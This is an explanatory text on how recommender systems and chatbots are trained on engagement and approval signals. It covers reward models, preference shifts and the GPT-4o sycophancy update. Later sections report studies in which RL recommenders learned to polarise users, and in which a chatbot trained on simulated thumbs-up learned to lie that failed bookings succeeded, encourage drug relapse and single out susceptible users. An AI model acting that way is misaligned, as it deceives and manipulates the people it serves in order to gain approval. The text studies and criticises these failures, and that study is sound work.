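A video with p = 0.30 loses 0.08β, and one with p = 0.10 loses 0.28β. Meta set the upper limit so that 80% of the videos above it had positive answers, and the lower limit so that 60% of those below it had negative ones. People had therefore said they would return for about 40% of the demoted videos.

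In a 14-day A/B test, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, with a margin of error nearly as large as the gain. Reports of content fell by 1.4% and "not interested" responses by 2.6%. These declines are better evidence that users liked the change than the rise in sessions is.

The abstract of Bakhshi and colleagues' 2025 preprint presents the survey question as a better way to capture "long-term user satisfaction and retention". The published abstract refers instead to whether a recommendation supports a future return, and Bakhshi and colleagues now acknowledge that next-day returns and a two-week test do not establish longer-run value. The narrower description is more accurate, since respondents forecast behaviour rather than judge whether it is worthwhile.

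### Asking about the whole experience

A question about the platform as a whole would measure long-run satisfaction better than a question about one video. Cunningham and colleagues found that companies ask such questions mostly to evaluate changes to the platform rather than to rank items, and that few changes detectably affect the answers. In a 2018 test, Facebook's switch to "meaningful social interactions" increased the number of people who gave the highest satisfaction rating by only 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect of the switch on general wellbeing.

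If 20% of users normally give the highest rating, a relative increase of 0.5% brings the share to 20.1%. Detecting this increase by the usual statistical standards takes about 2.6 million answers in each group. At a response rate of 2%, the company would have to survey about 130 million people per group to judge one change. The items a recommender chooses between have far smaller effects.

Narrower survey questions work better. For example, platforms have changed how often people report seeing nudity or experiencing bullying. Several participants also said that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers about individual items correlated with long-term retention, although, according to the review, no clear public evidence for this was known. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook included predicted "worth your time" answers when ranking political posts, and views of misinformation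 fell by 12%.

Users also make explicit judgements through buttons and settings. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes users' own controls and settings as the most robust evidence of long-term value where they exist, but only a fraction of users use them. A small "x" on each post for dismissing it is easier to use. When Facebook trained a model on these dismissals and used it in ranking, "worth your time" ratings rose by 3.3%, according to leaked documents cited by Cunningham and colleagues.

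Some human judgements used in ranking come from people other than the user. Google pays raters to assess search results according to written guidelines, and Facebook has used professional raters too. Raters can identify spam or falsehoods that users miss, but they can't know whether a particular person will be glad to have watched something.

### The Bradley-Terry model

PrefRec, the system that Xue and colleagues developed with Kuaishou, spares engineers from having to credit each recommendation by hand. Xue and colleagues argue that anyone can look at two histories of user behaviour and point to the better one. PrefRec turns such choices into a reward for each recommendation:

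1. A teacher compares two histories, each covering 100 requests for recommendations, and marks the better one or declares a tie.
2. A neural network, the reward model, assigns a reward to every step in both histories, based on the user's state and the recommendation.
3. The system adds up the rewards in each history. If the totals are R₁ and R₂, the predicted probability that the teacher prefers the first history is

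P(first preferred) = e^R₁ / (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

4. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the teacher's actual choice. This is the cross-entropy loss, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

The formula in step 3 is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians use to rank competitors from the results of paired contests. If the rewards add up to 2 in the first history and 1 in the second, the probability that the teacher chooses the first is 7.39/(7.39 + 2.72), or 73%. The loss is 0.31 if the teacher chooses the first history and 1.31 if the teacher chooses the second. In the latter case, the next adjustment raises the second total relative to the first.

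One comparison does not show which of the hundred recommendations made a history better. Over thousands of pairs, the model gives higher rewards to the kinds of recommendations that are more common in the preferred histories. Some of these may only coincide with busy periods, as football clips do during a World Cup, but the model will reward them too.

Comparisons also leave the zero point of the reward undefined. Adding 0.1 to the reward for every step would add 10 to both totals and change no predicted choice. But a policy that can keep people in the app would then gain 0.1 more from each additional request. Choices between histories of equal length therefore can't show whether another recommendation is better for the user than closing the app. If a user regretted both histories, the teacher would still have to choose one or call a tie.

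### From the reward model to a policy

PrefRec trains a reward model on the comparisons, uses it to assign a reward to each logged recommendation, and then estimates Q-values from these rewards. Its discount factor is 0.9 per request, so by the usual rule of thumb the Q-values mainly reflect rewards over only about ten requests, although PrefRec trained the reward model on histories ten times as long.

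In PrefRec, Xue and colleagues estimate the value of a state only from logged actions, because estimates for actions missing from the log are unreliable, but they give more weight to better-than-expected outcomes. If outcomes worth 0 and 10 are equally common, their average is 5, but PrefRec's estimate is 7 because it weights errors by 0.7 when the outcome is above the estimate and by 0.3 when it is below. This trains the policy toward the better results in the log. Training the reward model before the policy also helped, because a poor reward model can ruin the policy.

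The data came from about 100,000 users of a short-video platform. The researchers kept a fifth of these users for testing and estimated from their logs how well each policy would have done. PrefRec scored 21% higher than the best alternative on session length, 55% higher on visiting frequency and 30% higher on a mixture of the two. They did not test PrefRec on live users.

### What PrefRec's teacher prefers

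The script that served as PrefRec's teacher scored each visit from 0 to 5. For visiting frequency, it divided the user's average time between visits by the latest gap and rounded down. If a user normally opens the app once every 24 hours, a return after 24 hours scores 1, after six hours 4, and within 4.8 hours the maximum of 5. The script scored session length in the same way, relative to the user's average, and marked the history with the higher total as preferred.

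The reward model therefore learned to reproduce a formula that measures activity. If the woman starts checking the app compulsively, the script ranks her new history above her old one, even if she would prefer the old one.

The researchers used the script's scores both to label the histories and to evaluate the policies, so the reported gains depend on the same formula. The results show that PrefRec is good at increasing these scores, but not that comparisons are a better source of reward than the scores themselves, which the researchers had already calculated for every session. None of the methods tested used explicit rewards.

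Replacing the script with people would not solve the problem on its own. Xue and colleagues suggest hiring crowdworkers, but they treat it as obvious that a teacher will prefer a history of rising activity. Crowdworkers who followed that rule would produce the same labels as the script, but more slowly. To learn the user's own judgement, a company could show her summaries of two of her past months and ask which one she would rather repeat. The Bradley-Terry formula and the rest of the training would stay the same.

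### Reward models in current recommenders

Facebook Reels now uses a model that predicts how users would answer Meta's survey on how well videos match their interests. It is a small addition to the main ranking model, and its inputs include that model's predictions of likes, watch time and other behaviour. Meta reports that users agree with 63.2% of the matches the new model predicts, compared with 48.3% for the old rules, so more than a third of its predicted matches are still wrong. The new model identifies 66.1% of all matches, up from 45.4%.

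In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%. These changes are large compared with the gains of a fraction of a percent in other tests, and they are evidence that asking people can improve a feed without making them use it less. However, matching someone's interests is not the same as satisfying them. For example, betting videos may closely match the interests of a man who is trying to give up gambling.

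Kuaishou's questionnaire system also uses the Bradley-Terry formula, but without a separate reward model. It applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method developers use to train language models on comparisons. For each pair of videos, DPO trains the ranking model to raise the probability of the preferred video, relative to a reference model, more than that of the other. If the ranking model doubles the preferred video's probability and halves the other's, the logarithms of these two ratios differ by 1.39. With a scaling factor of 1, the formula then gives an 80% chance that the user prefers the first video.

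Kuaishou asks users about one video at a time, so they don't have to compare two. Li and colleagues give the questionnaire its own parameters so that billions of clicks don't drown out the few answers. They report that the system improved satisfaction measures in live tests, and Kuaishou has deployed it. As evidence that the answers are valid, they note that satisfied viewers were also more active than usual on the videos they were asked about. Some agreement between answers and behaviour is reassuring, but the survey is useful where the two disagree.

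Researchers have also begun to use language models as judges. In *Offline A/B Testing of Slate Recommendation Systems with LLMs* (2025), a language model reads a user's history and compares two lists of recommendations for their "user satisfaction potential". *Exploring Recommender System Evaluation* (2026) proposes replacing live A/B tests with simulated users that have memory and fatigue. Both methods are meant to evaluate recommenders before launch, not to supply the reward in a running service. Unlike a click count, a language model can recognise a misleading headline, but it still has to infer from a person's behaviour what she would have said if asked.

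These systems differ in whose judgement they learn, what it is about, and when the person or program makes it:

| System | Who judges | What they judge | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's satisfaction model | Users who answer a survey | One item they engaged with | Soon after using it |
| Kuaishou's questionnaire | Viewers who answer | The current video | While watching |
| Meta's interest model | Viewers who answer | How well a video matches their interests | Just after seeing it |
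| Retentive Relevance | Viewers who answer | Their own chance of returning for similar posts | Just after seeing a video |
| PrefRec | A script | Session length and visiting frequency | Afterwards, from the log |
| Language-model judge | A language model | Two lists of recommendations | Before launch |

None of them learns what users think of the service after several months. The workshop's participants suggested asking people about their last session when they next open the app, after the pull of the feed has faded. This would be a modest step in that direction, but companies have little research to guide them on longer intervals. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025), written by the team behind an experimental news service, found little or no published work on how users' experience of a recommender changes over time, or on how long a change to the recommender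 takes to have an effect.

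## Recommenders that change what their users want

Designers use surveys and behavioural logs to find out what users want. Users' preferences depend partly on what they see, so a recommender can earn more reward by changing those preferences as well as by satisfying them. Such a change is called a preference shift. It may be welcome, as when somebody discovers chess through a video app.

Suppose a woman watches a little of everything, and a recommender earns a reward of 0.5 per step from her. If it shows her clips of an angry political commentator instead, it earns only 0.2 per step at first. After two steps, though, she has acquired a taste for the clips, and the recommender earns 0.8 per step. Over H steps, the two strategies earn

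serving her current tastes: 0.5·H

shifting her tastes: 2 × 0.2 + 0.8·(H − 2)

Shifting yields more total reward than not shifting when the number of steps, H, exceeds 4. Over ten steps, it yields 6.8, compared with 5.0 without shifting. If the steps continue indefinitely and the system discounts later rewards, shifting yields more when the discount factor, γ, is above about 0.71.

### Narrower tastes without an incentive

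A myopic recommender has no reason to show this woman the clips, because 0.2 is less than 0.5. It can still narrow people's tastes through a feedback loop, which Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, analyse mathematically. In their simulations, the recommender shows a few items at a time, each of which can stand for a whole category. The user has a level of interest μ in each item and clicks on it with probability

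P(click) = 1/(1 + e^(−μ))

In the simplest case, a user's interest in an item rises by a small amount δ each time she clicks on it and falls by δ each time she ignores it.

If a user's interest in gardening is μ = 0, she clicks on half of the gardening videos she sees. If δ is 0.1, four clicks in a row raise μ to 0.4 and the chance of another click to 60%. At that point, μ grows by an average of 0.02 per showing, and faster as it rises. If she had happened to ignore those four videos, she would have drifted towards disliking gardening. Jiang and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild conditions, interest in an item the system keeps showing eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point.

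A simulation study compared five recommenders over 5,000 steps. Tastes became extreme fastest with a recommender that knew which items would gain interest most quickly, followed by one that knew the user's current interests exactly, then two bandit algorithms that had to learn from clicks, and finally random recommendations. With every recommender except the random one, the user's strongest interests soon narrowed to the five items that reinforced themselves most. Better predictions therefore made the problem worse. Exploration can also make it worse by finding these self-reinforcing items.

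Even random recommendations eventually produced extreme tastes, because in this model the user's own reactions cause the change and the recommender affects only its speed. Jiang and colleagues suggest a growing pool of items and a limit on how often each one appears. But if people become interested in topics rather than single videos, the limit would have to apply to a whole topic, such as gardening, and a keen gardener might resent that. The simulated user also does nothing to resist the change, whereas *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes ignore recommendations on purpose to stop their opinions from drifting.

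### Incentives from model selection

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study how a myopic system can acquire an incentive from outside. Auto-induced distributional shift is their term for a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. A recommender can cause one by changing what its users want or who uses it. For example, inflammatory articles may drive moderate readers away from a news site. The remaining readers are easier to predict, so the recommender seems to have improved.

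A learner trained only on the next response does not act on such an incentive, because its training does not reward it for the later benefit. However, engineers also choose between models. Suppose one version of a recommender happens to show the woman a few of the commentator's clips early on. By the tenth step its reward is 0.8 per step, while another version's is 0.5. Neither version was trained to seek later reward, but engineers who compare them at that point will keep the first and build on it.

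Krueger and colleagues tested an automated form of this selection called population-based training. It trains many models at once, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and makes random changes to settings such as the learning rate. In their first test with a reward, a model repeatedly chose whether to "cooperate" or "defect". Defecting raised the current round's reward by half a point but lowered the next round's by one point, so a model that maximises only immediate reward should always defect. Models with ordinary training nearly always did. With population-based training and a large population, models often cooperated, so selection had favoured an effect on the next round's reward that their own training did not take into account.

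A discount factor of zero was not a reliable safeguard either. In three of five runs, a Q-learning system with γ = 0 and no population-based training kept cooperating. It usually repeated its previous move, so it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

The researchers then simulated a news recommender. Each time it put an article at the top of the page, the user's interest in that topic grew, and users who liked the top article became more likely to return. Population-based training produced accurate predictions sooner, but users' interests and the mix of users also changed faster. Among models that were right more than 60% of the time, those from population-based training caused more change at the same level of accuracy. The researchers had built these changes into the simulation, so they showed only that selection can add to them.

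Krueger and colleagues moved each model to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it could not benefit from changes it had caused earlier. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation. Companies apply a similar kind of selection when they choose between rankings by their results after several weeks, although Krueger and colleagues did not study such tests.

### Learning to shift users' opinions

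A reinforcement learner with a long horizon has a direct incentive to change users' preferences, because its objective includes later rewards. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, call this behaviour user tampering. A system can learn to tamper if its recommendations affect users' opinions in a way that increases later reward. A trained system is tampering if it makes a recommendation that the same training would not have produced if recommendations could not change users' preferences.

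In one simulation, a recommender makes 30 recommendations from a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user starts by clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each right-wing article he is shown makes him more likely to click on left-wing ones, up to a maximum of 75%. The researchers based this rule on studies in which exposure to opposing views made people more polarised, but they heavily simplified the effect.

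They trained a Q-learning system on five types of user. With left-wing users, it went through three phases:

1. In roughly the first quarter, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, and the responses revealed what kind of user it had.
2. In the second quarter, it showed mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicked on them.
3. In the second half, it showed mostly left-wing articles to a user who was now more partisan.

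If seven or eight right-wing articles raised the user's click rate from 40% to 75%, the system would lose about two clicks in the second phase and gain about five in the third. It used the same strategy on right-wing users, with left and right swapped, and on types of user that were absent from its training. For centrists, whose opinions it could not change, it recommended articles that matched their existing tastes.

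A recommender could get a good result without tampering. Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude policy that chose sources at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever had the best click rate. It earned a similar total reward, although it showed some polarising articles by chance. The Q-learning system still arrived at the tampering strategy every time they retrained it. A safer policy with nearly the same reward may exist, but ordinary training is not designed to find it.

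Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, used a different model of users, in which tastes are points on a circle. Following an idea from economics, people in the model gradually adopt preferences that are convenient given what they expect the feed to offer. All users started near the same point. People whose tastes lay in two regions of the circle chose more predictably, so the system could get more engagement from them.

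In a study by Carroll and colleagues, an RL recommender shifted users' tastes and concentrated them in one region. A myopic recommender did the same to a smaller degree. The researchers say they chose a setting in which an RL system would act on its incentive to manipulate preferences, and that it may not do so in real settings.

### Estimating a shift before launch

Their main purpose was to show that a company could predict such shifts before launching a recommender. The method has three steps:

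1. Engineers take logs of the lists people saw and the items they chose, and train a model to estimate each person's changing preferences. They have to assume a rule that links preferences to choices. Here, the chance of choosing an item grows exponentially with its value to the user.
2. They let the new recommender produce a list for a simulated user. The model predicts her choice, adds it to her history and updates her estimated preferences. Repeating this shows how the recommender would change her tastes over time.
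3. They compare the result with "safe shifts", changes in preference that they trust not to be harmful.

Engineers can then train the recommender on an objective that penalises departures from the safe shifts. In the simulation, each item's score was the sum of its value to three versions of the user: her current self, her initial self, and the self she would have become with a random feed. Once the woman likes the commentator's clips, each one is worth 0.8 to her current self. If the other two selves value it at 0.2, its score is 1.2. A varied feed is worth 0.5 to each of the three, so it scores 1.5. The recommender no longer gains by shifting her tastes, however long the horizon.

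The simulated recommenders earned the following totals for each version of the user:

| Recommender | Value to current self | Value to initial self | Value to random-feed self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| RL | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| RL with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The penalised system got 30% less engagement than ordinary RL and 8% less than the myopic system. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss from the penalty as slight, but it is large for a company that considers a gain of a fraction of a percent a success.

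These figures come from a test in which the researchers knew exactly how users' preferences changed. When they had to learn this from logs, the penalty still helped, but the learned model overestimated the total of the unpenalised RL system's three values, at 8.9 instead of 6.3. A company would find it hard to notice such an error, because it can check the model's predictions of what people choose but not its estimates of what they want.

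The method also depends on which shifts in preference count as safe. If the standard is a person's initial preferences, any new interest, such as chess, counts as a departure. Carroll and colleagues would ideally know how preferences develop when people can see all the available content and choose freely from it. Nobody can do this, so they use a random feed as an approximation.

A random feed reflects whatever people upload, and in the simulation it also moved users' tastes, towards the opposite region from the RL system, so it is not neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far a system may move someone's preferences in a single step and in total. This movement is also measured against a baseline, which designers still have to choose, and the appropriate choice depends on the person's culture and stage of development.

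### Which self decides

If the woman comes to love the commentator, her earlier and later selves will disagree about whether the recommender served her well. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight ways of deciding whose judgement counts. Three of them give these totals for the woman over ten steps, if her original self values each clip at 0.2 and her later self at 0.8:

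| Whose judgement counts | Varied feed | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Each self judges its own moment | 5.0 | 6.8 |
| The final self judges all ten steps | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| The initial self judges all ten steps | 5.0 | 2.0 |

RL recommenders that add up engagement implicitly use the first rule, because each click reflects the user's preferences at the time. The second rule favours the clips even more strongly. This is a problem for measuring long-run satisfaction, because when a company asks users at the end of a year whether the service was worth it, the service may already have changed what they want. A recommender rewarded for their answers could learn to change users' preferences so that they say yes.

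The third rule protects the woman from the commentator but has its own drawbacks. If a man already believes in conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep recommending them to him and may even draw him back after he changes his mind. Initial preferences can also be based on a wrong idea of what life will be like later. Carroll and colleagues (2024) give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. An assistant that serves his initial wishes encourages him to become one, and he ends up hating it.

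Carroll and colleagues suggest a more cautious rule, which allows a policy only if every self the person could become would consider it at least as good as doing nothing. If doing nothing means showing the varied feed, the clips fail, because the original self gives them 2.0 and the varied feed 5.0. But chess would also fail if the first lessons bored her and she later came to love it, since the rewards could be exactly the same. More generally, Carroll and colleagues point out that the same rewards can describe influence people would welcome and influence they would find outrageous. Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people which of their preferences they would be happy to have changed, which supplies information that these rewards leave out.

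A short horizon only partly prevents a recommender from learning to change what its users want. It keeps the recommender from learning strategies that take many steps, and it makes gradually changing a user's tastes less rewarding. But it also fails to account for delayed harms, such as the loss of trust that clickbait causes. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every incentive to influence people.

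### Removing the incentive by design

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to avoid deciding which preferences are good. They classify preferences as a "delicate" part of the system's environment, meaning that designers can't easily specify a reward for them and deliberate action can easily damage them. Their method lets the system influence preferences but doesn't reward it for doing so.

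To score a recommendation, the system calculates the reward it would bring if the user's preferences developed as they would have after some default recommendation. If the woman's tastes would have stayed the same by default, the commentator's clips earn 0.2 at every step, or 2.0 over ten steps, so they score lower than the varied feed, which earns 5.0. The calculation leaves out the change in her tastes, which was the only source of the clips' extra reward.

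Removing the incentive to change users' preferences does not keep those preferences close to a baseline, as a penalty is meant to. A recommendation can still change the user as a side effect, even if its score does not depend on that change. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider the method safe only if preferences are "stable", so that unintended influences are unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens when pressed in the right spots but stays shut when handled at random. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. In the feedback loop that Jiang and colleagues describe, tastes are not stable in this sense, and removing the incentive would not prevent them from narrowing.

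The calculation also requires a model of how preferences respond to recommendations. Experiments can't generally identify the required effects over more than one step, because nobody can observe a user who has seen the clips for a week but whose tastes have developed as if she hadn't.

### When influence is manipulation

Influence includes any effect a recommender has on what people do, believe, feel or want. A preference shift is an influence on what they want. Manipulation is a narrower idea, and its definition is disputed even for humans. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, organise the competing definitions around four criteria:

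| Criterion | Question | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Does changing the person increase the system's reward? | A system may never act on an incentive it has |
| Intent | Does the system change people systematically because this serves its objective? | Outsiders can rarely examine how it makes its choices |
| Covertness | Are people unaware of how the system is trying to change them? | Hardly anyone understands how a recommender works |
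| Harm | Would the person have been better off without the influence? | The answer depends on a baseline |

A system can intend to influence people, in this sense, without having a mind. One test is whether it behaves differently when its influence would have different effects. By this test, the Q-learning system in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation has intent, because it acted to polarise only the users whose opinions it could change. The myopic recommenders that Jiang and colleagues studied do not, even though they can narrow a person's tastes just as much.

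Covertness doesn't distinguish these two systems well, since users of either are unlikely to know what is happening to them. Asking users whether the system changed them is also unreliable, because the question itself can lead them to say it did. Neither simulation can show whether users are harmed, since a user who clicks on more left-wing articles than before may be better informed or just angrier.

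These distinctions affect the choice of remedy. Removing the incentive to manipulate users can stop a recommender from learning to do so, but people can lose interests they valued even without manipulation. A recommender may also try to change a person's tastes openly and with their agreement, as a language-learning app might by making foreign films less daunting.

### Evidence from real users

The studies of feedback loops, model selection and tampering all rest on mathematical models or simulated users. They show that an incentive to change preferences can exist and that standard algorithms can act on it if people respond as the models assume, but they are not evidence that a deployed recommender has done so. Deployed systems often have less scope to change preferences because they optimise over short horizons and stay close to earlier versions. Spotify, however, deliberately builds listening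 habits, which is at least a mild form of changing what people want.

Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2023) tested the best-known claim about deployed systems, that YouTube's recommendations lead people towards extremism. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* used survey answers and browsing records from 1,181 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of alternative and extremist channels came from a small group who already had high levels of racial and gender resentment. These people often subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. People who did not subscribe rarely saw the channels recommended.

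Browsing records alone cannot show what a person would have watched without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) used bots to estimate this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. The bots first copied the viewing of real users. Some then kept copying them, while others followed YouTube's recommendations according to a fixed rule. On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan content than the real users had chosen, and the difference was largest for heavy consumers of partisan videos. When bots with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations adapted after about 30 videos, and the homepage took longer.

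In *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* (2023), Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues used 100,000 automated accounts. As the accounts kept following recommendations, a growing share of what they were shown came from conspiracy channels and other problematic sources, particularly for very right-wing accounts. The share never exceeded 2.5%, but more than a third of the accounts encountered at least one such recommendation.

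These audits are evidence that YouTube did not send large numbers of ordinary viewers to extremist channels in the period they cover. They were all done after YouTube changed its recommendations in 2019, so they can't rule out that it sent many viewers to such channels earlier. Audits that use bots can measure what YouTube recommends to a person with a given history, but bots have no tastes, so these audits can't show whether months of recommendations would change what that person wants.

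Experiments with people come closer to measuring this. In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), nearly 9,000 participants used a site resembling YouTube with either balanced or slanted recommendations. The slanted recommendations had little effect on people's policy views, but the exposure was short. Gauthier and colleagues found a political shift among some X users, which is evidence that a deployed ranking influenced them, but not that the ranking had learned to change people's views to increase engagement.

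A recommender's influence on a single judgement is easier to demonstrate than a lasting change in what people want. In the laboratory study *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), cues about whether a system predicted that a person would like a song affected the person's rating of it. Negative cues had more influence when people trusted the system more. But a rating given right after a cue is weak evidence of what someone will want to hear a month later.

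Even a lasting change in behaviour may not reflect a change in tastes. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform that wanted to reduce late-night use. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform promoted videos in which celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% during the campaign week and overall use by 2.18%, and use remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

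People's apparent new taste for celebrity videos after the campaign may reflect a change in the recommender's estimate of their tastes rather than in the tastes themselves. Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had underestimated how much some users already liked such videos and had rarely shown them any, so it had little data that could correct the error. The campaign supplied the data, and afterwards the recommender gave more weight to related videos. The researchers support this explanation with evidence on which videos people saw and which users reacted most, but they infer tastes from behaviour.

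A company could separate the two explanations by giving two groups different recommenders and then switching both groups to the same feed, like the post-period in Google's ad experiments. The shared feed would have to ignore each person's viewing history, because a personalised feed would carry over what the earlier recommenders had learned. Any remaining difference in what the groups chose would be evidence that the recommenders had changed the users. To find out whether users welcomed the change, the company would still have to ask them, preferably before and after the experiment.

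## Chatbots trained on user approval and engagement

Developers train chatbots in a similar way to recommender systems, although chatbots have no feed to rank. A chatbot's language model, a neural network that generates text, writes answers to a question. A reward signal scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores often come from a reward model fitted to the judgements of paid raters. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that companies are increasingly interested in their own users' reactions, which cost them nothing.

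### Familiar signals, different content

A thumbs-up on a chatbot's answer is an explicit but rare signal, similar to a like on a post. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a reward model that predicts which messages from Meta's chatbot will get a "love" reaction, which users give to only about 0.1% of messages. The paper combines this model with separate ones for helpfulness and safety.

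Conversation length is the chatbot counterpart of watch time. Twenty messages about a dripping tap may mean that the user enjoyed learning about plumbing, or that the earlier answers didn't fix the tap. Return visits measure retention, as they do for a feed. A user may come back because the last answer helped, because they are lonely, or because they have stopped trusting their own judgement.

Unlike a feed, a chatbot writes its own content, so training it on approval changes that content directly. On Facebook, by contrast, publishers had to notice that divisive posts did well and then write more of them. A chatbot can also tailor an answer to one person, whereas a video has to work for many viewers. If a user asks about a family quarrel, for example, the chatbot can repeat her own version of it.

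People also ask chatbots for advice, which makes their immediate reactions less informative. Someone who asks whether to stop speaking to her sister can't easily judge the reply, because she doesn't already know the answer. She gives a thumbs-up within seconds but may need months to find out whether the advice was good. By contrast, a reader who clicks on a misleading headline quickly learns that the article is disappointing.

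### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic, agreeing with users and flattering them too much. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

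OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

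Suppose a man asks whether he should give up his job to sell an untested invention. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary reward and has a 30% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and has a 70% chance. If thumbs have weight w and the primary reward has weight 1 − w, the totals are

candid: 0.8·(1 − w) + 0.3·w

flattering: 0.6·(1 − w) + 0.7·w

At w = 0.2, the candid answer wins by 0.70 to 0.62. At w = 0.5, it loses by 0.55 to 0.65. The switch happens at w = 1/3, so a moderate change in the weights can reverse which answer training favours, even if nobody's opinion of either answer has changed. (The numbers are invented, and OpenAI's account gives no weights.)

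Before the launch, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, but none of them tracked sycophancy. In small A/B tests, users seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly report sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite these subjective warnings because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

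The A/B tests were a poor check on the new reward because they measured much the same thing. OpenAI uses them to compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and patterns of use. A model that has learned to please people in the moment should do well on these measures. The testers' unease was vaguer, but it didn't depend on the thumbs ratings.

In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer test might have revealed that some users grew tired of the flattery, but it would not have revealed a problem among users who kept coming back for it.

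OpenAI then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B tests look good. It also began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process and said it would give more weight to hands-on testing. These are sensible responses to the failure it described. But its explanation of that failure is the company's own early assessment, which does not separate the effect of the thumbs data from that of the other changes.

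According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, a later *New York Times* investigation that looked beyond this update found that OpenAI had optimised ChatGPT for higher engagement. The newspaper also identified nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious such crises can be, but not how often chatbots cause them or whether a different reward would have prevented them.

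Some users also became attached to GPT-4o. Heath recounts in *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next* that when OpenAI launched its successor, GPT-5, in August 2025, so many people missed the older model that the company quickly brought it back. Their protest was a strong stated preference, which could reflect good experiences, dependence, or both. A company that counted only returning users could not tell which.

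### Manipulation learned from simulated users

The year before the GPT-4o episode, Williams and colleagues had demonstrated the danger under controlled conditions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta that had already gone through safety training, and repeated three steps:

1. The model talks to simulated users. A second language model plays the users and gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.
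2. An algorithm called Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) makes replies like those with a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those with a thumbs-down less likely. It needs only separate ratings, not comparisons between two replies.
3. The updated model talks to the users again.

The simulated users asked for four kinds of help, and in each case some harmful reply could earn approval. In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to tell users that their booking had succeeded, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. When users were unsure about doing something harmful, it learned to play down the risks. It also learned to agree strongly with users' political views, however extreme. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds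 of training.

In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded harmful replies. That is unrealistic for the therapy conversations, since many people would rather hear a hard truth than encouragement to relapse. The researchers therefore repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such replies, the model learned to identify them from the conversation and encouraged only them to relapse, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

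Targeting susceptible users can increase a chatbot's approval rate. Suppose, for example, that 20 of 1,000 users are susceptible, and that they approve of encouragement 90% of the time and of candid advice 30% of the time. The other 980 approve of encouragement 10% of the time and of candid advice 70% of the time.

| Policy | Approvals from the 980 | Approvals from the 20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
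| Candid advice for everybody | 686 | 6 | 692 |
| Encouragement for everybody | 98 | 18 | 116 |
| Encouragement for the 20 only | 686 | 18 | 704 |

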